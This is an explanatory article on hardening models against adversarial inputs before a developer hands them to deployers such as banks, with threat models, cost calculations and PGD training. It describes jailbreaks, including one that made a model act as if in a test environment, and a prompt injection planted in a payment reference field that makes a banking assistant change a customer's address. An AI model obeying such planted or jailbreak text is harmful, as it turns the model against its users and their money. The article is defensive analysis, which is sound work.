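# Adversarial hardening of models before third-party deployment and its limits

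## Who trains the model, who deploys it and who attacks it

Adversarial hardening is training that makes a machine-learning model withstand adversarial inputs, which are designed to make the model behave wrongly. The developer trains and hardens the model before release, and the deployer, a second organisation, puts it to use. In the mid-2000s, researchers were already studying adversarial inputs aimed at spam filters. Work on image classifiers took off from about 2013, and the field has since spread to language models, which now answer customers, write software and operate other programs on a user's behalf.

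Hardening a model is more difficult when one organization trains it and another deploys it. A developer that runs its own model can observe attacks and patch against them, but one that hands the model over has to guess during training what attackers will try against a product it may never see. The deployer will also often change the model before anyone attacks it.

### The parties and what they stand to lose

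In a hypothetical case, a software company trains a language model for customer service, hardens it and supplies it to a bank. The bank fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller dataset, 50,000 of its old customer chats. It then compresses the model by quantization, storing each weight (a number, set during training, that helps determine how the model responds) in 4 bits instead of 16. This shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of its size and lets the model run on cheaper machines. Finally, the bank connects the model to account tools that let it look up transactions, change a customer's address and start a payment.

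The software company knows how it trained the model and which attacks it trained against, but not what the tools can do or who will prompt the model. In practice, its control over the weights ends at the handover. After that it can offer a new version, but the bank may not install it. If the model fails badly, the company could lose its reputation and its other customers, and perhaps face legal trouble.

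The bank, by contrast, knows its customers, its tools and the changes it made, and it decides who can send the model input and how often. But it usually doesn't know how the model was trained. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* points out that developers that publish weights tend to keep the training data, code and method private. The bank therefore cannot easily work out which attacks the hardening covered unless the developer tells it. The bank is also responsible for the money and customer data at risk.

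An attacker may be a customer of the bank who tries to talk the assistant into something it should refuse, or an outsider with no login who plants text or an image where the assistant will later read it. Both control only the assistant's inputs, and they risk little beyond a blocked account and some wasted time.

The deployer can be the attacker too. This bank has no motive to strip the safeguards from its own assistant, but another organisation holding the same weights might, and it controls everything. There is plainly an appetite for this: the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a word for models whose refusals someone has removed, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. (A search count is a loose measure. It shows supply and says nothing about what people do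 with the models.)

### How a model changes hands

Publishing a model's weights is the most open way to hand it over. In October 2026 Meta released an open-weight version of its Muse Spark model, so anyone may download, run and change the weights. The model has 816 billion parameters (weights) and runs on two Apple desktop computers, according to Reuters' *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Both deployers and attackers can therefore get the model without asking Meta.

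A licensed copy on the customer's own machines is a narrower arrangement. On 6 May 2026 the French bank La Banque Postale announced a three-year deal to run the language models of Mistral AI, a French developer, on servers in its own data centre. The first phase covers 5,000 employees, and the planned uses include customer relations and fraud prevention, according to La Poste Groupe's *La Banque Postale signs a strategic partnership with Mistral AI* (2026). Mistral will also place a team inside the bank's development teams, which keeps the developer involved after it hands over the model. HSBC signed a similar self-hosting deal with Mistral in December 2025, which includes future upgrades, according to Reuters' *HSBC taps French start-up Mistral to supercharge generative-AI rollout* (2025). With each upgrade, Mistral hands over a new version, and a bank that has fine-tuned the old one has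 to decide whether to repeat that work.

Sometimes another firm comes between the model's developer and the organisation that deploys it. The Paypers' *SBS launches sovereign AI platform for banks with NVIDIA* describes a platform sold by SBS, a French supplier of banking software. The platform puts NVIDIA's open Nemotron models inside a bank's own environment, adds NVIDIA's guardrail software and feeds in data from the bank's core systems. NVIDIA trains the model, SBS assembles the product and the bank runs it. Under this arrangement, each firm can easily assume that one of the others has tested the complete product.

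The model may also arrive as a file on a personal device. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) reported in May that Google's Chrome browser by default downloads Gemini Nano, a small language model, to desktop computers as a file of several gigabytes. Some functions, such as proofreading, need an additional set of weights, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*. Since September 2025, independent app makers have also been able to call the 3-billion-parameter model on Apple's devices from their own apps, as iPhone in Canada's *Apple’s New On-Device AI Framework Opens Doors for Smarter Apps* (2025) explains. Those app makers are deployers who never handle the weights, while every user, including hostile ones, has the file on disk.

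Access through the developer's own service is different. On 19 October 2026 the Dubai bank Emirates NBD announced that it would use OpenAI's GPT models for customer engagement and compliance work and connect them to its internal systems. This closely resembles the invented bank's arrangement, except that OpenAI runs the model, on infrastructure in the UAE, according to Gulf News' *Emirates NBD taps OpenAI’s UAE infrastructure*. A developer that runs the model can keep its filters in place, watch for misuse and close accounts. In 2026 Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused its Claude models, according to CBS News.

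When a developer hands over a model's weights, the deployer does not get the developer's filters and monitoring. The only protection the deployer gets automatically is whatever the developer trained into the weights, which is the basic case for hardening a model before handing it over. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that with open weights the safeguards are "effectively meaningless". That is fair for safeguards that run in the developer's service, and for users who set out to remove the trained-in ones, but it is too strong for a deployer like the bank, which wants the safeguards to work.

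### An image, a jailbreak and a prompt injection

The classic adversarial input is an image. For example, an attacker alters a stop sign so that a person still recognizes it but an image classifier mislabels it. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022), a survey of the field, lists stop signs, eyeglasses, T-shirts and facial makeup among the physical objects that researchers have turned into attacks. With a digital image, the attacker can be subtler and change the pixels by amounts too small to notice.

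The perturbation set is the set of changes that researchers assume an attacker can make. For images, they usually define it by limiting the size of the change. For example, they may limit how much each pixel can change or how many pixels can change. The perturbation set is one part of a threat model, which is a full description of the attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources.

Attacks on language models have no such clear limit, because an attacker can write anything. A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In 2026 Mindgard, which sells AI security, announced that it had jailbroken Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. CBS News reported that Mindgard's researchers interfered with the model's standing instructions and got the model to operate as if it were in a test environment, after which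 it produced material on weapons and terrorism. The process took a week. The account is Mindgard's own, and Moonshot had not answered CBS News's request for comment.

A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in material the model reads, that is meant to turn the model against its user. At the invented bank, an outsider could send a customer one cent and write instructions to the assistant in the payment's reference field. When the customer asks days later what came in that week, the model looks up the transactions, reads the reference and, if the attack works, starts changing the address on the account. The customer has typed nothing hostile and may not notice the change. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim, so training a model only to distrust its user does not prepare it for this attack.

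### What the attacker can see, and how to count success

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can calculate, for any input, which small changes push the output furthest in the direction it wants. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, so it has to work by trial and error, and the number of queries it needs becomes a constraint. It needs fewer if the system returns confidence scores along with its answers, because it then learns something from each failed attempt.

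Chen and Liu use "grey-box" for the cases in between, where the attacker knows part of the system. An attacker without the target model's weights can also use a transfer attack, which it develops on a model whose weights it does have and then uses on the target. If the bank's model is derived from published weights, the attacker can do all the preparation on the published copy.

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that a model handles correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still handles correctly under attack. If the bank's assistant correctly handles 950 of 1,000 ordinary requests, and 700 of them after a tester has tampered with each, its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 70%. The 70% is an upper limit, because it covers only the attacks the tester tried and a better attack could lower it.

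The attack success rate needs more care because it can be calculated per attempt or per target. Suppose a tester picks 100 target requests that the assistant should refuse, tries ten prompts on each, and succeeds in 50 of the 1,000 attempts. The success rate is 5% per attempt, but if those 50 successes cover 40 different requests, it is 40% per target. The per-target rate matters more to an attacker who is willing to keep trying, though a vendor trying to sell its product may prefer to quote the lower figure.

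### How much access attackers have in practice

Academic papers often assume that attackers have extensive access to a system. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) checked those assumptions by asking 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access in their systems. The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8%, let outsiders send queries and see the outputs. Another 25.1% said outsiders had no access. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could access both the model and its inputs, which a white-box attack with adversarial inputs requires. The share rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required.

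Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that respondents allowed with the number that published black-box attacks need.

| Queries open to an outsider | Share of respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
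| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks fall in the query-limit row with the fewest systems, apart from the row for limits above 100,000 queries, which has only a handful. The paper describes this as a mismatch between research and practice, which is accurate as a description of what researchers study. It is less reassuring for defenders, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher or absent, and those rows account for about 24% of respondents.

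The survey is limited evidence for a case like the bank's. Its answers are self-reported and date from April to July 2023. It excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, and over half of the respondents described models whose inputs have between 10 and 1,000 features, which does not sound like chat assistants. The questionnaire also grouped clients with employees as insiders. That group would presumably include a bank's own customers, who can query its assistant all day.

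The 4.1% figure is the most likely to mislead. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) said they fine-tune a third party's model. Someone who fine-tuned a published model and kept the result private could truthfully answer that outsiders have no access to their model, even though any outsider could download the original. Grosse and colleagues did not ask about this, but they do call for more work on transfer attacks.

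### The risk that hardening lowers

Write f_θ for a model with weights θ, x for an input and y for the correct response. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's response gets worse. The attacker adds a change δ to the input and may choose any δ in the perturbation set S. Hardening tries to lower this quantity:

R(θ, S) = the average over examples (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

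The part in brackets represents the attacker, who finds the permitted change to each example that makes L largest. R is the average of the resulting losses over all examples. Adversarial training, the main method of hardening, lowers R by generating attacks during training and teaching the model the right response to them. For a language model, y may be a refusal, and the plus sign is shorthand because δ may be a rewording or a hidden paragraph. If L is 1 for a wrong response and 0 for a right one, R is the share of examples on which some permitted attack succeeds, and robust accuracy against the worst permitted attack is 1 − R.

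The developer lowers R(θ, S). The bank, however, runs a model with other weights, θ′, because it fine-tuned and compressed the one it received. It also faces another set of attacks, S′, because it connected the model to tools and so opened new ways in, the payment reference among them. The risk that the bank actually carries is R(θ′, S′), and the gap between the two splits exactly:

R(θ′, S′) − R(θ, S) = [ R(θ′, S) − R(θ, S) ] + [ R(θ′, S′) − R(θ′, S) ]

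The limits of hardening come from these two differences. The deployed model is no longer quite the model that the developer hardened, and the attackers do things that the developer did not train against. (Training does not bring R(θ, S) down to zero either, but the developer can at least estimate that shortfall with its own tests.)

The first bracket, which comes from the change of weights, can be positive or negative, because fine-tuning doesn't necessarily weaken a model's defences, though nothing protects them. The second cannot be negative if S′ contains everything in S, because enlarging a set never lowers the maximum over it. Suppose, with made-up numbers for the bank, that attacks of the kind the developer trained against succeed on 10% of examples at handover and 25% after fine-tuning and compression, and that the figure rises to 45% once attackers can also use the payment reference.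 The developer's test report would still give 10%, which is correct for the model at handover but not for the one the bank is running.

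## Deciding whether to harden before release

Developers have reason to harden a model before release because most deployers can't do it themselves, and some of the damage from an unhardened model can't be repaired once the weights are out. However, hardening takes computing time and usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and the deployer may undo part of it by changing the model. Deployers also know how they will use the model, which is a reason to leave the work to those who can do it.

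### Why the work falls to the developer

Adversarial training requires many attacks, people who know how to build them, and a lot of computing power. The hypothetical bank has few attacks to train a defence on, because almost all its old customer chats come from people who wanted help with their accounts. It probably also has nobody to do the training.

In a 2020 survey by Siva Kumar and colleagues, only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) uses this figure to argue that most companies shouldn't try. Companies that aren't ready to do this work also have good reason to want a model that someone else has already hardened.

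Cost also favors hardening before release, because the developer pays for it once and every copy of the model benefits. If hardening costs $3 million and 100 deployers use the model, that comes to $30,000 each. Hardening may still be expensive. Raff and colleagues estimate that training a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary one, but they take that multiple from Madry and colleagues' 2018 work on image classifiers, so it may be far off for language models.

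Companies that deploy the same model also share its weaknesses. An attacker who found a jailbreak like Mindgard's for Kimi 2.6 could try it on every company running that model. The developer cannot recall the weights after release, and the weights do not include its filters, so training before release is its last chance to protect every copy.

### How much released models differ

Released models differ in how well they resist attacks, so there is reason to ask developers to try harder. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

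One set of tests covered agent hijacking, CAISI's term for prompt injection against a model using tools to carry out a task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instruction as those built on the US frontier models. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and sent out login credentials. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that R1 tried to send out two-factor codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the US models.

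The jailbreak results were further apart. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests and the US models to 8%. (Ticong gives ranges of 95 to 100% and 5 to 12%, which presumably cover a different mix of models or requests.)

CAISI is not a neutral party. It evaluates Chinese models under a presidential plan for American AI, and the Commerce Secretary used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates". But it later published a result favorable to a Chinese developer. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, from July 2026, covers an open-weight model that Z.ai had released the month before. CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on a practice set, picked the best one for each model and situation, and then tested those with four malicious tasks hidden in emails, calendar events or documents. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

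CAISI then used an automated system that searched repeatedly for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones. This second test used only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so it is weak evidence for ranking the models.

GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing a working software exploit and had no openly malicious wording. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models did. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, also attempted offensive cyber work when CAISI and its British counterpart tested it that month. CAISI's published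 findings on Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 cover capability and either censorship or cost, but not resistance to attack.

The newest comparison is from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, prompt injections compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Allowing 15 attempts raises the rate considerably. If the attempts were independent, a model compromised by about 17% of single attempts would be compromised 94% of the time within 15. Even so, 94.3% is worrying for a family of models that SBS is already packaging for banks.

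None of these tests compares the same model with and without hardening, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from training. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the US models with their developers' filters on and the open-weight models without filters, because that is how a company hosting its own copy would run them. This makes the assessment a poor test of training methods, but about the right comparison for a deployer choosing between a developer's service and a downloaded model. GLM-5.2's lead over the other open-weight models is better evidence that the weights themselves matter, since all of them ran without filters.

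### The argument that most companies do not need it

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies would lose money on a robust model. They reason from a simple cost comparison. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks and z the accuracy that hardening gives up. An ordinary mistake costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, while the hardened model gets an attack wrong only as often as it gets anything else wrong. The two models then cost the same when

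c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z)

The left side represents the ordinary model and the right side the hardened one. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to z = A·p. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are hostile, the hardened model is worth having only if its accuracy stays above 94.05%.

Hardened models tend to lose accuracy on ordinary inputs because they give up signals that are useful there but easy to manipulate. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, calls this loss a "robustness tax" in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). One of its examples is an image defence that cut accuracy on unaltered pictures of faces from 99.43% to 94%. If an error on an ordinary input does as much harm as a successful attack, about one input in 18 would have to be an attack before that defence prevented more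 harm than it caused.

The weak point is the assumption of equal costs. Solving the equation without it gives

z = c_a·p·A / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a·p)

(The paper's general version is missing a z, though its result for equally harmful errors is correct.) Suppose a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. With the same 95% accuracy and 1% hostile inputs, the hardened model could now lose almost 48 points of accuracy before it did more harm overall than the unhardened one. Nobody would deploy such a model, but the example shows how much the answer depends on the relative harm of the two errors. Raff and colleagues accept this, and give the example of a loan that a bank approves by mistake. An honest customer may pay it back, while a fraudster has already moved the money abroad.

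They also think that attacks are rare. In their view, a white-box attacker has usually had to break into the company first, and could then cause harm in easier ways. For example, the intruder could change a patient's record instead of subtly altering a medical scan to fool a classifier. Attackers with partial knowledge do much worse, succeeding 33% of the time or less in one set of experiments where white-box attackers always succeeded.

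This is reasonable for a company that keeps its model private. It doesn't fit a model whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker doesn't have to steal it. One of Raff and colleagues' own case studies is of this kind. Cylance sold an antivirus product that ran on customers' computers, and people took it apart, found the list of features it treated as safe and added those features to malware. Raff and colleagues conclude that robust training was one of the only workable remedies in this case.

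The paper also recommends that governments and their suppliers, banks, and companies whose customers build on their models make robustness a priority. A developer supplying the invented bank fits two of these categories, although the paper's concern about suppliers is mainly that a hacker could compromise one to reach its customers, which is a somewhat different problem. The paper's title is therefore a bad guide to its recommendations for developers who hand over their models.

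Raff and colleagues' best argument is that cheaper remedies exist outside the model. Criminals defrauded a Chinese government tax office of $77 million by using stolen photos and deepfakes to get past its facial recognition. The researchers point out that the office could have registered people in person and issued each a cryptographic key. They also suggest making users sign up with a credit card, adding rules written by people, retraining often enough that old attacks stop working, and checking a random sample of decisions by hand.

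The invented bank could do something similar by making customers confirm any change of address in its app. That would stop the attack through the payment reference even if it worked on the model, and the bank should do it whether or not the model is hardened. But the software company can't add this step itself, and it can't assume that all its other customers will add it.

### A break-even calculation

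Raff and colleagues' model assumes near-perfect hardening, but it is more realistic to assume that hardening stops only some attacks. For example, a hypothetical service handles 1,000,000 requests a day, and each successful attack costs $200. Hardening cuts the success rate per attack attempt from 40% to 10%, but it also raises the error rate on ordinary requests by one percentage point, and each error costs $0.10.

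Hardening then reduces the average cost of a hostile request from $80 to $20, saving $60. It also adds errors on 1% of nearly a million daily requests, which cost about $1,000 a day at ten cents per error.

| Hostile requests a day | Savings from hardening | Cost of added errors | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | $1,000 | −$940 |
| 17 | $1,020 | $1,000 | +$20 |
| 1,000 | $60,000 | $999 | +$59,001 |

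The break-even point is about 17 hostile requests a day, or 17 in a million. A public service that can move money could easily receive more. An internal tool for summarising meeting notes might not get one in a year, in which case its users would have the extra errors from hardening without any benefit.

The result depends heavily on what errors and attacks cost. If an ordinary error costs $5, perhaps because the customer gives up and phones a call centre, the break-even point rises to about 830 hostile requests a day. If a successful attack costs only $2, it rises to about 1,670.

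A developer can measure some of these inputs. It can estimate the fall from 40% to 10% by running its own attacks before and after hardening, and it can measure the extra errors on its own test data. Both figures may change once a deployer modifies the model.

A model's developer generally cannot know how many hostile requests each deployer will receive, or how much harm either kind of error will do there. Both depend on who can reach the model, which tools it controls and what other checks the deployer has in place. Grosse and colleagues' survey found that access alone varies widely.

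The developer therefore has to choose for a mixed group of deployers. Suppose 100 deployers run services like the invented one, and 95 get one hostile request a day while five get 1,000. Hardening costs each of the 95 about $940 a day and saves each of the five about $59,000. The group gains roughly $206,000 a day, although 95% of its members would be better off with the ordinary model. The developer could offer both versions, but it would then have to trust deployers to know how many hostile requests they get.

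### What the average leaves out

Very different patterns of loss can produce the $200 average. If 9,999 of every 10,000 successful attacks cost $100 each and the other one costs $1 million, the average is still almost exactly $200. At 1,000 hostile requests a day, 400 attacks succeed against the unhardened service, so a million-dollar loss would occur about every 25 days on average. With hardening, it would occur about every 100 days.

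Past incidents may not include the rare attacks that cause very large losses. A deployer that reviewed 1,000 successful attacks would have about a 90% chance of finding no million-dollar loss among them. If it found none, it would estimate the average cost at $100 per attack and value hardening at half its true worth.

The calculation also treats attacks as separate events, but copies of the same model can fail together. An attacker who finds a method that works on the shared weights can use it on many deployers in one afternoon. A bank might absorb one bad loss, and an insurer might cover it, but neither can count on other institutions being unaffected that day. Of all the reasons to harden, I expect this is the one an average reflects least well in practice, and no deployer sees it in its own accounts.

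### False confidence and slower patches

Hardening can also do harm if people trust it too much. FAR.AI divides defences into only two groups, those that attackers have broken and those that nobody has yet seriously tried to break. A deployer that reads "adversarially hardened" in a sales document may assume that its model is safe from attack.

Suppose the invented bank's confirmation step stops 80% of the attacks that get past the model. With the step but no hardening, 8% of attacks succeed (20% of the 40% that get past the model). If the bank trusts the hardening and drops the step, 10% succeed, slightly more than with the step alone. With both, 2% succeed. The bank is less likely to drop the step if the developer states which attacks it tested and how many succeeded, but the developer can't prevent it, since the bank decides what to remove.

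Another objection is that filters are quicker to fix than models. A company can update a filter on the day it learns of a new attack. Changing the model takes more training, more testing and a new release, which deployers then have to install. For a developer that runs its own service, this is a strong reason to put money into filters as well as training.

Once a developer hands a model to others, a filter helps only if they run it. A deployer such as a bank can install one, but it has to learn about new attacks and keep the filter current, and people who download the model to misuse it will leave the filter out. Attacks that the filter misses still reach the model, so a deployer with an outdated filter relies on whatever training the developer did before release.

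## Training a classifier against worst-case inputs

Adversarial training is easiest to understand on image classifiers. They choose from a fixed list of answers, and researchers can specify exactly how much an attacker may change each pixel. Neither is true of a language model, so the results on images are something like a best case for hardening, though they are still not very good.

### The min-max problem

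The developer wants the weights θ that make R(θ, S), the average loss under the worst permitted attack, as small as possible:

min over θ of { average over examples (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ] }

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulated the training of neural networks as a min-max problem, where the attack is the inner maximization and training is the outer minimization. They borrowed this formulation from robust optimization, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s.

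Earlier defences mostly targeted particular attacks. With this method, if the inner maximum is small enough for an input, no permitted change to that input can fool the model, even one from an attack nobody has invented yet. But nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network in reasonable time. Developers instead use an attack algorithm that finds a bad change, which may not be the worst one, so the guarantee no longer holds.

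### A linear classifier by hand

For a linear classifier, the worst change is easy to find. Suppose one has weights 1.3 and −0.7 and answers "yes" when its score is above zero. For the input (1, 0.4), the score is 1.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 1.02.

Now suppose an attacker can move each coordinate by up to ε. Reducing the first coordinate by ε lowers the score by 1.3ε, and raising the second by ε lowers it by another 0.7ε. The total drop of 2.0ε is the largest the attacker can cause. At ε = 0.5 the score is still positive, at 0.02. At ε = 0.6 it is −0.18 and the answer flips.

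If an attacker can change each input value by up to ε, a linear classifier's score can fall by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so many tiny weights can be as dangerous as a few large ones. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If every weight were 0.01, changing each value by 8/255 of the brightness range, which is hard to see, could lower the score by about 0.96.

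Hardening this classifier would mean relying less on the second coordinate. If that coordinate's weight were zero, the score would be 1.3 and the classification would not change until ε reached 1. But the classifier would lose any information the second coordinate provides about other inputs.

### One step of training

In a deep network, the most harmful direction changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several small steps and recalculates the direction at each one. Mądry and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photos in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. They let the attacker change each value by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. One training step went like this:

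1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change to each, within the limit of 8.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which to move each value to raise the loss.
3. Move every value by 2 in that direction.
4. Project back into the perturbation set, by returning any value that is now more than 8 from its original to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken seven steps.
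6. Update the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered images, using the correct labels.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula, in which α is the step size and Π is the projection:

x_(t+1) = Π[ x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(f_θ(x_t), y)) ]

For example, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If it starts at 125 and the gradient points upwards, it goes to 127 and then to 129, and the projection returns it to 128.

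Mądry and colleagues justify the weight update with Danskin's theorem, which implies that a small step against the loss gradient at the worst input lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold for their networks, and PGD only approximates the worst input, but the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

Madry et al. also tested whether PGD gets close to the worst input. For several images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended in different places, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD gets close, though they accept that much worse inputs could exist in isolated spots it doesn't reach. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients.

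### What the developer has to choose

The first choice is the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. Chen and Liu list four common ones: the number of values changed (ℓ0), the total change (ℓ1), the Euclidean distance (ℓ2) and the largest change to any single value (ℓ∞). Mądry and colleagues used ℓ∞. If the attacker in the linear example had to stay within a Euclidean distance of ε instead, the score could fall by only 1.48ε and the answer would stay the same until ε reached about 0.69. Training against one norm leaves the model unprepared for changes that are small under another, and for rotations or stickers, which may not be small under any of them.

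The second choice is the size of ε. A larger value prepares the model for stronger attacks but makes the task harder to learn. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some learned only to put every image in the same class, so the researchers had to use much larger networks. Training is useless once ε exceeds half the range of pixel values, because an attacker can then turn any image into the same grey square.

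More attack steps find worse inputs, but each step needs another pass through the network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual ten-step attack makes a training iteration take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Raff and colleagues give a multiple of 100 to 1,000. Hardened models also tend to need more parameters and training images, which may account for much of the difference.

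### When training against a weak attack fails

A developer can avoid most of that computation by attacking with one large step instead of several small ones. For a linear classifier, a single step finds the exact worst case, but training a deep network this way can fail badly. Mądry and colleagues found that with a large ε, their networks learned to handle the narrow range of changes that a one-step attack produces, but did poorly on ordinary images and had no resistance to PGD.

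A developer can detect this collapse by comparing attacks, because a collapsed model resists one-step attacks but fails against multi-step ones. Newer one-step training methods avoid the collapse at moderate perturbation sizes, but it can return at larger ones. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares a one-step method, N-FGSM, with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-100, a version of the photo task with 100 classes. The figures are robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

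| Training method | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM, one step | 22.68% | 14.57% | 10.30% | 0.00% |
| PGD, ten steps | 23.78% | 15.61% | 10.93% | 4.13% |

Up to 16/255, the lower-compute method is only about a point behind the other. At 32/255 it has no robustness left, although the other method's 4.13% is hardly useful either. On CIFAR-10, FreeAT, another lower-compute method, fell from 28.04% at 12/255 to zero at 16/255, where ten-step PGD still had 22.29%. A developer who tested only at 8/255 would not see either collapse.

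Models can also overfit to a stronger training attack, though less dramatically. The CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained on seven-step PGD got 50.0% of images right against the same seven-step attack, but 45.8% when they let the attack run for 20 steps. The first figure is the one a developer would get by reusing its training attack as its test. (A hardened model can overfit to its training images too. Its robust accuracy then keeps rising on those images while it stalls or falls on new ones, so developers need to track it on images they have held back.)

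AutoAttack was a response to tests that make defences look stronger than they are. It combines four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, one that looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and one that queries the model without using gradients. Croce and Hein, who created it, ran it on 49 published defences in 2020. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that robust accuracy was lower than the original papers claimed in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. A developer should probably distrust any robustness figure that comes only from the people who built the defence.

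### What hardening costs in clean accuracy

The network that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 was 95.2% accurate with ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues constructed an example in which some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. One feature of the input indicates the right answer 95% of the time, and the attacker can't change it enough to matter. Many other features each weakly indicate the answer. Together they are almost always right, but an attacker can reverse them all by changing each one slightly.

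In this example, a classifier that uses only the dependable feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. One that reaches 99% on ordinary inputs has to rely on the hints, and its robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a method called TRADES the same year, which lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. It minimises

L(f_θ(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of D(f_θ(x), f_θ(x + δ))

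where D measures how far apart the model's two outputs are. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any change in the output under attack, whether or not the original answer was right. A higher β favours robustness, and Bartoldson and colleagues used β = 5.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 hardened image classifiers with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The hardened models were less accurate on unaltered images, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet (a set of larger photos in 1,000 classes) and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published an accuracy figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points.

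Losses of this size would raise the break-even point for the hypothetical service that handles a million requests a day. If hardening added errors on 7.6% of its ordinary requests instead of 1%, the service would have to receive about 127 hostile requests a day to justify it, up from 17.

The averages include many old models, however, and the best recent ones lose less accuracy. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for hardened image classifiers, gets 93.68% of unaltered images right. That is about one point below the ordinary model the leaderboard lists for comparison (94.78%), though that model is smaller and had far less training data. It is about six points below the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison (99.5%). For a developer, the relevant comparison is with the model it would otherwise have released.

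### Results from 2017 to 2026

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach". Their hardened classifier for handwritten digits was still 89.3% accurate under their strongest attack. On CIFAR-10 the figure was 45.8%, which they called significant but "far from satisfactory".

They also found that the CIFAR-10 model did much better when the attacker lacked its weights. Its accuracy under the seven-step attack was 50.0% with white-box access, 64.2% when they built the attack on a separately trained hardened copy, and 86.0% when they built it on an unhardened one. (A variant called ensemble adversarial training prepares for transfer attacks by generating some of the training attacks on other models.)

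RobustBench now gives comparable figures for about 100 CIFAR-10 models. It tests each with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 and uses a lower figure if someone has found a better attack. These are some of its entries as of April 2026:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
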